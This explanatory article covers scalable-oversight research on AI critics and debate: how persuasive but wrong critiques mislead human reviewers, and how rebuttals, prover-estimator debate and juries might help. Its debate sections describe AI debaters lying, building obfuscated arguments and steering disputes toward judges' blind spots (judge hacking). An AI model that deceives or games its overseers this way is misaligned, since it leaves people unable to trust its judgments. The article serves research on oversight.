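# Persuasive but wrong critiques and how they mislead human judges

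## Critics, judges and the errors a critique can cause

An AI critic is a language model that lists the flaws it finds in a text, an answer or a piece of code. Companies and conferences now give these lists to the people who review the work. The lists often help, but some of the flaws on them do not exist, and a well-written but wrong critique may lead a reviewer to reject good work. Researchers have investigated this problem through experiments with critique-writing models, staged debates, and studies of how people take advice from machines.

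A reviewer might read a report on a drug trial and find its conclusions sound. A critic then tells her that the survival curves cross at about month six, so the single ratio in the abstract is misleading. The criticism is specific, uses the right vocabulary, and describes a problem that real trials sometimes have. In the underlying data the curves don't cross, but in the figure they run close together around month six. She looks at the figure, decides that the critic must have seen something, and sends the report back.

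The reviewer is invented, but critiques like this one exist. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, gave models the text of scientific papers without the figures, and some of the reviews still contained confident, concrete criticisms of the figures. Such comments were rare, but they can mislead because they look just like ordinary reviewer feedback.

The *judge* gives the final verdict. In the story the judge is the reviewer, and in some experiments it is an AI model. The *critic* is the person or model that writes a *critique*, a claim that the work has a particular flaw. A *sound* text lacks the flaw that the critique alleges, though it may have others. The trial report could have other faults, and the critique of its curves would still be wrong. A *false alarm* is a verdict that a sound text is flawed.

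### Why judges work with critics

Human judges often evaluate text they cannot fully check. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI note in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that thoroughly checking code or facts about the world takes a lot of effort and expertise, yet training language models depends on people doing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the scores, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. A judge's mistakes can therefore affect more than the text being judged. If people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the procedure trains models to merely sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

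Even judges with experience and time miss flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied contractors who had a median of five years of Python experience and spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code. Their critic model, CriticGPT, caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. It also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". One of the experts behind *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) credited an AI reviewer with spotting that swapped numbers in a paper had produced a physiologically impossible value. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

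The use of AI reviewers has grown. King and Worthington note that the AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

All of this assumes, as Saunders and colleagues openly state, that judging a critique is easier than judging the work. Their example is that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. This is often right when the critique is true, because the judge can look at the line the critic points to and see the bug. Rejecting a false critique can be much harder. To be sure that a function does not fail on some rare input, the judge may have to work through the whole function, which is the work the critic was supposed to save.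 McAleese and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when designing their training data, and warn that contractors may struggle to validate critiques that make obscure claims.

A judge in that position has reasons to give in. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to contrary information. They expect it to grow when people believe the system knows more than they do. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a feasibility study suggesting that a detailed AI critique influences which issues human supervisors attend to. Such a critique could therefore sway a verdict even if the judge rejects some of its claims.

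### How experimenters arrange the parties

In the simplest arrangement, *critique assistance*, the judge can see a model's critiques while looking for flaws in the work. Saunders and colleagues showed each judge up to eight critiques. McAleese and colleagues pre-filled the review form with the model's comments and let the judge delete, edit or add to them.

In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues to the judge for one answer. Michael and colleagues used it as a baseline and made it deliberately harsh by assigning the adviser either the right or the wrong answer at random. The adviser was therefore wrong half the time, and a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%. In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always defers is right as often as the adviser is, which can be very often.

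In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposing answers before a judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. A *rebuttal* is a more limited version, in which the other side disputes a critique before the judge reaches a verdict. In the drug trial story, the rebuttal would be a short note from the report's author giving the survival figures for month six.

### Missed flaws and false alarms

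A judge can go wrong by passing a flawed text or by rejecting a sound one. A critic can reduce the first error while raising the second, and the way critics work makes this likely. McAleese and colleagues found that the chance of catching a bug rises with the number of claims a critique makes, and that models which invent more bugs also catch more real ones. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer-architecture submissions, found much the same across papers: where the AI review recovered more of the human reviewers' comments, it also tended to raise more points that matched no human concern. (Some of those may have been valid points that the humans missed.)

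A wrong critique is not yet a false alarm, since the judge can throw it out. Doing so costs time, however, and Trębacz and colleagues put both costs into the rule by which they decide whether a comment is worth showing. Its value is

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where P stands for a probability, C for a cost, and "false alarm" for the wrong comment itself. With made-up numbers: a comment with an even chance of being right, which saves two hours if right, takes half an hour to check and does an hour's damage if wrong, is worth 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The team accepted a critic that finds somewhat fewer bugs in exchange for one that developers would trust. For automated checks during training they hold the opposite view, and think over-sensitivity acceptable there. A critic that suits one of these jobs may be a bad choice for the other.

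A hypothetical example shows how the two errors combine. Of 100 texts, 80 are sound and 20 are misleading. One judge reviews them alone, and a comparable judge reviews them with a critic that objects to every text.

| | Judge alone | Judge with a critic that always objects |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading texts flagged (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Sound texts flagged (of 80) | 8 | 24 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 82 | 72 |

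With the critic's help, the judge caught 16 misleading texts instead of 10, but also raised 16 more false alarms, so correct verdicts fell by ten. Counting only the flaws found would make the critic look like a success. The share of flagged texts that were actually misleading fell from 10 of 18 to 16 of 40. A judge who approved every text would have been right 80 times, more often than the assisted judge, while catching no misleading texts. Overall accuracy should therefore be reported with the number of misleading texts missed and the number of false alarms.

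The critic's effect on accuracy depends heavily on the mix of texts. The critic raised the share of misleading texts flagged from 50% to 80% and the share of sound texts flagged from 10% to 30%. If a fraction *p* of the texts is misleading and those rates hold, the critic changes accuracy by 0.30*p* − 0.20(1 − *p*), which is zero at *p* = 0.4. On a test set split evenly between sound and misleading texts, it would raise accuracy from 70% to 75%. On a set of only misleading texts, it would raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, and the test could not reveal the increase in sound texts wrongly flagged.

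Catching six more misleading texts outweighs rejecting sixteen more sound ones if missing a misleading text is more than about 2.7 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. That may well be the case in a security review.

*Over-reliance* means doing worse with an assistant than without it on the cases the assistant gets wrong, as when false alarms rose from 8 to 24. *Under-reliance* means still giving the wrong verdict when the assistant is right, as the assisted judge did on the four misleading texts that got through.

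Some critics always object. Saunders and colleagues made their model write a critique even when the answer was perfect, and used separate scores to estimate whether the answer had a flaw and whether the critique was good. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four models to review 200 articles already published in leading journals. Of the 800 reviews, 605 recommended major revision or rejection, and one model did so every time. When Hamroun planted a single flaw in each manuscript, the models caught between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. Publication does not prove a paper sound, and a demand for major revision may rest on valid points, so the 605 recommendations are not all mistakes. But a recommendation that a model gives to every paper can't help an editor identify the bad ones.

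### Tests that leave out sound texts

Many tests of critics could not have detected the damage in the example. McAleese and colleagues reported their main results on two sets of code, both with known bugs. Saunders and colleagues found that assisted reviewers wrote down more critiques, but the counts alone could not separate valid critiques of poor answers from misleading critiques of valid ones. So they had people write deliberately misleading answers, record the intended flaw, and then judge whether the reviewers' critiques were valid.

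In real deployments, too, a persuasive but wrong critique can count as a success. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and take this as a sign that the comments raise real issues. But a wrong comment that persuaded the author to change the code would also count. Their other evidence, that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, is harder to explain by persuasion.

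*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven earlier AI-reviewer systems and benchmarks, only one of which fully measured false positives on clean papers. In the paper's own benchmark, twelve systems review papers with planted errors and copies without them. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to the clean copies were clearly false. Mathematical objections were false far more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

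AI models, helped by mechanical checks of the mathematics and numbers, decided which objections in these figures were false. No human judge gave a verdict on any paper, so the benchmark measures wrong critiques and not false alarms. The rate is also a share of all objections, so it can rise even when the number of false ones falls. A longer prompt cut one model's false objections on the machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but its total objections fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from about 9% to 13%.

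### Three things called confidence

Writers on this subject use "confidence" for three different things, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

The first is the critic's stated confidence, as in "90% sure that this is an error", which may be a poor guide to the chance that the critic is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence, and later to choose between standing by the answer and saying "I don't know". The ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. In four models that answer without extended reasoning, a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher numerical rating than a randomly chosen wrong one only 51% to 68% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models were rating their own answers, so the result may not apply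 to critiques of other people's work, but it is a reason to ask for a critic's track record before trusting its percentages.

A critic can also convey confidence through tone, without stating a number. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had models open their explanations with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", and people believed the answers more when the phrase was more confident. Longer explanations also raised belief without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, so a critique can sound more certain just because it is longer.

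The third is the judge's certainty about the verdict. Michael and colleagues had judges state a probability for each answer and scored them by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right one, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge loses about 0.15 points for putting 90% on the right answer and 3.3 for putting 90% on the wrong one, so judges can expect to score best by reporting the probabilities they believe. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. The judges' calibration in debates was fairly good overall, but they were overconfident when they felt very sure. Certainty about a verdict also differs from trust in the adviser, and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) asked participants to rate the two separately. Showing people how uncertain the model was about its whole output lowered their confidence in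 their own final answers from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale.

In a randomized experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence an AI adviser displayed, and that this shift could persist after the adviser was gone. The shift made most participants' calibration worse.

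## Theory: when an opposing reply should restore accuracy

A judge who can't check a critique or rely on the confidence behind it could hear from the other side before deciding. The main argument for expecting this to help comes from *AI safety via debate*, in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate game for training AI agents. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

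One of their examples is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so the judge favors Bali again. Alice's objection was a persuasive but wrong critique, and it failed only because Bob knew about the expedited service and still had a turn to speak.

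### How one flaw can settle a long argument

Irving and colleagues show how this could work on a much larger problem, counting prime numbers. For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to test a million.

The rules require Alice to split her count, so she says that 41,538 of the primes lie below 500,000 and 36,961 above. The judge checks that these add up to 78,499. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number, which Alice says is prime and Bob says is not. The judge tests it, and Bob wins. The judge has done about twenty additions and one test, without having to count the primes.

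The same procedure protects a correct count. If Alice had given the right total and Bob had objected anyway, her count for every half he challenged would have been correct, and she would have won the final test.

For a reply to restore accuracy, whoever is right must be able to find and explain the opponent's error, and the judge must be able to recognise it. In the drug trial story, the report's author needs the survival figures for month six, and the reviewer has to see that they settle the matter. If the author has lost the data, the reply fails even though the critique is still wrong. Irving and colleagues add that the two debaters should be about equally strong, because a much stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute.

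The judge also has to do some checking. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reports tests of AI judges on code and logic problems, recommends finding out whether the judge responds to a critique by verifying something or simply treats it as testimony. Most of the benefit in those tests came from the critic's first message, and removing the rebuttal rounds barely changed the judges' accuracy.

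An honest reply helps more when the rules hold a liar to one specific claim. Irving and colleagues tested this with programs that argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The AI judge saw only six pixels, which the two sides took turns revealing. The honest side won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name its digit in advance, but on only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Similarly, a single figure can refute a critic who says that the curves cross at month six, but a critic who calls the survival analysis "questionable" can always switch to another complaint.

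The judge was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and no debate, so debate seems to have helped a great deal. But a later version of the experiment, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, found that debate barely beat pooling the AI judge's verdicts over many random sets of pixels. Refutation may therefore explain less of debate's benefit than the theory suggests.

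A debater can win the game by finding one flaw in any of the opponent's arguments. That rule suits a proof, but the conclusion of a report that combines many weak pieces of evidence may still hold if one of them is wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated that confidence.

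### Knowing that an answer is wrong and saying why

An opponent may be able to tell that something is wrong without being able to explain it. Saunders and colleagues compare three abilities of a model: generating an answer, discriminating (telling whether an answer has a flaw) and critiquing (naming the flaw). A model that discriminates better than it critiques detects some flaws that it does not explain to the judge. They found no clear trend of this gap narrowing as models grew, and concluded that even their large models detected flaws they did not articulate. Their models were from 2022, and the gap may be different now.

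The comparison also implies that a good critic should be unable to write a convincing critique of a sound answer. Suppose a judge calls an answer flawed whenever the model's critique is convincing. The judge's verdicts can then match the model's own ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones only if its critiques are convincing for flawed answers and unconvincing for sound ones.

How close a critic can come to this depends on the task. In one artificial task used by Saunders and colleagues, the answer is a list of true-or-false values that must satisfy many conditions, each involving three of the values. A critique names one condition that it says the answer breaks, and the judge can quickly check whether that is true by looking up three values. Saunders and colleagues chose their artificial tasks partly because critiques were easier to evaluate than answers. For code, a critic could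 come closer to this if it had to supply an input on which the function fails.

### What a rebuttal has to do

The earlier example had 100 texts and a critic that always objects. Now each text's author can reply before the verdict. The first two rows of the table repeat the earlier results, and the last two add possible new ones, again with invented numbers.

| | Misleading texts flagged (of 20) | Sound texts flagged (of 80) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
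|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| With the critic | 16 | 24 | 72 |
| With the critic and a rebuttal that mostly defeats wrong critiques | 14 | 8 | 86 |
| With the critic and a rebuttal that halves both numbers | 8 | 12 | 76 |

Both rebuttals improve on the critic alone, but only one improves on the judge working alone. If a rebuttal overturns a fraction *w* of the false alarms and a fraction *r* of the correct catches, the number of correct verdicts is

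72 + 24*w* − 16*r*.

When *w* and *r* are equal, this comes to 72 + 8*w*, which can never exceed 80. It reaches 80 only when the judge dismisses every critique, which is equivalent to having no critic. To beat the unaided judge, the rebuttal must weaken wrong critiques more than right ones, by enough that 24*w* − 16*r* is greater than 10.

The rebuttal that halves both numbers makes the judge less accurate than working alone, whatever the mix of misleading and sound texts. With it, the judge flags 40% of misleading texts and 15% of sound ones, compared with 50% and 10% alone. With the better rebuttal, the judge flags 70% and 10%, which is more accurate than working alone on any mix that includes misleading texts.

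A rebuttal might not help judges tell sound texts from flawed ones, because people who write flawed texts also write replies, and some will do it well. Having the last word may also help regardless of who is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had debaters write simultaneously because earlier work had found that judges could favour the second speaker. Irving and colleagues suggest either doing the same or holding each debate twice with the order reversed.

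### Errors that neither side can locate

Bob won the argument about primes because he knew which half of the count was wrong, but in practice he might not know. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original theory gave the honest side unrealistic computing power. They designed debates that an honest side with limited computing power can win, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For code, this would mean documentation that answers every plausible critique in advance.

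People had already run into the problem in experiments. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe research at OpenAI in 2019 on how evaluators could get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. Their human debaters argued mainly over simple but counterintuitive physics questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises their finding that debaters on the wrong side could build *obfuscated arguments*, which are long, complicated chains of argument to which the other side had no short reply.

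*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that originated with Barnes. Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that she is wrong. She then divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob would have to factor the number to identify a false claim, and there is no known fast way to do that. If each round has ten claims, one of them false, and Bob guesses, he will follow the error through five rounds in about one of every 100,000 debates.

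A wrong critique could take the same form. For example, a critic might reanalyse the drug trial in fifty steps and conclude that the drug doesn't work. The author has several replications showing that it does, and is sure that one of the fifty steps is wrong, but can't find it. The judge sees a detailed critique that the author can't answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is *prover-estimator debate*, in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. In the last round, a human judges the claim. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate was, but only if she got the direction right.

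Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats the trick, it will be off by at most one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the error.

A weakness of the method is that Bob can also give low probabilities to the parts of a sound argument. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

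The method rejects correct arguments that have no stable version, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety. For a reviewer of texts, these rejections would be false alarms. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Three of the co-authors found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, still lists trying the method with human debaters as an open problem.

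### Questions on which judges are reliably wrong

A perfect rebuttal still fails if the judge is wrong about the point on which it depends. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that when a judge's errors are systematic, debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Random errors would be less of a problem because debaters could not plan around them. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right is called *judge hacking*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes it as the default outcome of training with debate unless something restricts the debaters.

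In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. He would let Bob choose a set of questions no larger than that fraction and answer them however he likes in the judge's place. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives Bob's answers. A report whose conclusion depends on one reading of one figure would be vulnerable, even if the reading is correct. A report with several independent lines of evidence would have a better chance.

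The fraction depends heavily on which questions it covers. A judge might be wrong on very few of the questions people normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every dispute towards strange questions that the judge usually gets wrong. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. One suggestion in the discussion was to compare judges with larger teams of experts who take more time. Another was to raise ε until the method stops making progress and then lower it a little, which sets ε by usefulness rather than safety.

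Another possible remedy is to use several judges. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote in 2018, and Carro and colleagues report a 2026 argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that diverse juries may reduce judge hacking. The mathematics goes back to Condorcet's theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. If three jurors make independent errors and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. With five jurors, this rises to 84%.

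On a question where each juror is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 35% for three jurors and 32% for five. Voudouris expects juries to help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but warns that they can amplify a bias the jurors share. A debater looking for blind spots would target questions where the jurors share a bias, and adding jurors who think alike would then lower accuracy. When Carro and colleagues enlarged panels of AI judges from three to seven, accuracy did not reliably improve.

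## Critique-assistance experiments: reviewers given a model's list of flaws

In critique assistance, nobody rebuts the critic, so the reviewer must decide alone which of the alleged flaws are real. OpenAI ran the two founding experiments in 2022 and 2024, with models much weaker than today's. There have been few later studies with human reviewers, and most are small. This research shows fairly well how many more flaws people find with a critic's help, but much less well how often the critic persuades them to reject sound work.

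### Summaries with planted flaws

Saunders and colleagues gave reviewers a passage of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, a question about one aspect of it, and a summary that answered the question. The reviewers had to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model and could copy any of them into their own list with one click. Each model critique had a score between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of how likely it was to be valid and helpful. All the assisted reviewers saw these scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores influenced them.

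Samples from a separate test of critique quality show what such lists look like. One summary used "principals" where it meant "principles". Three of the model's critiques suggested "principles" and scored between 0.58 and 0.73, while two others suggested adding an "l" or an "a" to "principals" and scored 0.13 and 0.15. A human rater accepted the first three and rejected the other two. The scores predicted the rater's judgments poorly on another summary, where the rater rejected a critique that scored 0.51 and accepted one that scored 0.16.

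The main experiment used summaries written by the model, honest summaries written by people, and misleading summaries in which the same people had planted a flaw. These people later checked which critiques had found the planted flaw and which of the other critiques were valid. In the table of main results, the figures for invalid critiques are rough estimates calculated from the two rows above them.

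| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found (misleading summaries) | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid (misleading summaries) | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per misleading summary (rough arithmetic) | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Model-written summaries with at least one critique | 54% | 78% |
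| Mean rating of model-written summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The critiques clearly helped people find planted flaws, though they still missed more than half. The effect on the model's own summaries is harder to interpret because nobody had established which of them were sound. Reviewers working alone found nothing to criticise in 46% of these summaries, compared with only 22% for reviewers given critiques. Saunders and colleagues read the lower ratings as a sign that the extra critiques changed people's sense of quality, but some of the change could come from false alarms.

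Most of the additional critiques were about minor problems, although reviewers also reported more major and critical ones. Complaints that the summary had left something out increased the most. Reviewers edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used and included the rest unchanged.

### More valid critiques and more invalid ones

Assisted reviewers wrote more invalid critiques than unassisted reviewers because they wrote more critiques overall, while the share that were valid barely changed. If 0.62 valid critiques per summary made up 73% of the total, the unassisted reviewers wrote about 0.85 critiques per summary, of which 0.23 were invalid. The same calculation gives about 1.35 critiques per summary for the assisted reviewers, of which 0.39 were invalid.

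Invalid critiques appear to have risen by about 70%, and reviewers ended up with roughly one more wrong critique for every two additional right ones. Saunders and colleagues don't report the invalid counts, so these figures are estimates from rounded averages, with sizeable margins of error. The extra critiques may be worth having for a writer who wants a list of things to check, but less so if an editor treats every critique as a reason for rejection.

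The validity check covered only misleading summaries, so it can't show how often a wrong critique would lead a reviewer to reject a sound one. Every misleading summary had a real flaw, so a reviewer who called it flawed was right, even if the reason was wrong. On a sound summary, the same wrong critique could be the only reason a reviewer calls it flawed. The share of valid critiques would also be different for sound summaries, because any critique of a summary with no flaws is invalid.

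The checkers' judgments are also open to some doubt. They had written the misleading summaries, so they knew the planted flaw better than anyone, but they had no special authority on whether other complaints about their writing were fair.

An earlier trial varied how many of the model's critiques reviewers saw. Reviewers recorded 0.74 critiques per summary with no help, 1.06 when shown four of the model's critiques, and 1.31 when shown eight. The second four added almost as many as the first four (0.25 against 0.32). Plenty of real flaws may have remained to be found, or reviewers may accept a fairly steady share of whatever they see, in which case a longer list would produce more critiques even for a flawless summary. Reviewers spent about the same average time per summary with eight critiques to consider as with none, 6.3 minutes.

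Saunders and colleagues ran one test that included honest summaries, but with an AI judge. The model had to pick the honest summary from a pair in which the other was misleading. One method used the model's direct estimate of whether each summary had a flaw. The other generated several critiques of each summary and compared the scores of the best ones. Generating more critiques made the second method more accurate, but it never did as well as the direct estimate. The second method erred when the best critique of the honest summary outscored the best critique of the misleading one. Some of these critiques of honest summaries may have been true but trivial, since the scoring model may have favoured nitpicks over serious flaws.

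### CriticGPT and bugs that do not exist

McAleese and colleagues tested a critic based on GPT-4 on code instead of summaries. They used two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also ran an AI critic on the altered code and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The second set consisted of ChatGPT's own errors that an earlier rater had caught, which tended to be milder and easier to spot.

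Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. They had a description of the known bug and rated whether each critique had caught it, whether it had missed anything serious, and whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem.

CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons. After reading the human reviews, McAleese and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to people making fewer comments, then to their unfamiliarity with some programming libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

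The models also nitpicked and invented bugs much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate as quite high. In one example, CriticGPT reviewed a short program for encrypting text. It warned that the program imported a library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure one, and that it ignored a tag that reveals tampering. McAleese and colleagues say at least one of the comments on this program is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which, and a reviewer who didn't know the library would have trouble guessing.

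Since longer critiques catch more real bugs and contain more invented ones, McAleese and colleagues built a search that lets the user choose the balance. The critic writes 28 candidate critiques, each of which attaches comments to quoted pieces of the code. A second model, trained on the raters' preferences, scores the candidates, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

score + *k* × number of quoted pieces.

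Suppose, with invented numbers, that one critique scores 2.0 and has three quotations, while another scores 1.4 and has five. If each quotation adds *k* to the score, the first critique ranks higher at *k* = 0.2 (2.6 to 2.4) and the second ranks higher at *k* = 0.4 (3.4 to 3.2). Raising *k* gives more thorough critiques with more spurious claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for the people using the critiques, and finding out would have required a separate set of training data for each setting, which was too expensive.

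Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT did. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT, however. They mainly contributed by deleting comments, which they did often, and more rarely added new ones. Their reviews still contained more spurious complaints than those of contractors working alone, because they didn't delete enough of them.

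OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of CriticGPT, acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated bugs, but doesn't give a rate. It does report that a second trainer preferred an assisted person's critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time. That figure measures how good the critiques looked to another trainer.

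McAleese and colleagues came closest to testing critiques of sound work when they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that it had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave only 6% a similarly poor rating.

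Real errors that the first contractor had missed probably explain much of the difference. But CriticGPT had also selected the answers it found suspicious, and some of its critiques may have persuaded contractors to mark down good answers. Experts with plenty of time could have separated these effects by rechecking the downgraded answers. In the contractors' favour, they didn't accept in the other 76% of cases that the critique had found a serious problem.

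CriticGPT is no longer current. Trębacz and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on it, wrote in 2025 that it was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. They also found that the trade-off between catching real flaws and inventing false ones can be eased. When GPT-5 saw only the lines of code that had changed, it made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code, it could check possible flaws before reporting them, and it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms.

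### When reviewers had to pick the better answer

Both OpenAI teams also asked reviewers for a verdict that could be right or wrong, and neither found a clear benefit from the model's critiques. These tests got much less attention than the counts of flaws, but they are closer to what a judge does.

Saunders and colleagues began with a task in which reviewers compared answers. They planned to treat the pooled view of five unassisted people as the truth and to show that critiques brought a single reviewer closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, but the model's critiques produced only a small one that could have been due to chance. Assistance made comparisons faster, but measuring any effect took so much extra labelling that the team dropped the task and counted critiques instead.

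The standard used to judge reviewers may have been part of the problem. If a critique alerted a reviewer to a flaw that all five unassisted people had missed, the reviewer would have been marked wrong for noticing it. People also agreed on which answer was better in only about 75% of comparisons.

McAleese and colleagues used a firmer standard of correctness, which was whether a solution passed its tests. They took difficult programming-competition problems and paired a solution that passed with one that failed. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one, without being able to run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution while the critic got only one attempt at each critique. They also used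 an early version of the critic without the search.

These results are weak evidence about current critics, and they don't show that the critiques did harm. Having judges choose between two answers may also hide false alarms. If a critic always objects, the judge can compare its objections to one answer with its objections to the other, but a judge who sees a single text can't make that comparison.

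### Professional reviewers at work

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, compared 72 reviews by 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and asked each developer to review one program from scratch, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a list of exactly the planted problems, which the researchers falsely presented as the work of an AI.

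Developers reported an average of 11.8 issues when they started from GPT-4's review, compared with 7.7 when they worked from scratch. But the median share of planted problems they found was 50% either way, even though GPT-4's reviews had already pointed out 42% of them on average. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the developers mostly stayed with the parts of the code that the AI had commented on and found hardly any other planted problems. Reviews written from scratch commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those that started from GPT-4's review. The study is small, and its estimate is compatible with GPT-4's help having halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted problem.

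Even an accurate critique can mislead a reviewer, because a list of minor complaints can use up attention that the reviewer would have given to a more serious problem. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted problems an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional complaints an average of 1.6. One of those complaints was that a piece of code was sound but might benefit from more comments. GPT-4 missed a planted bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

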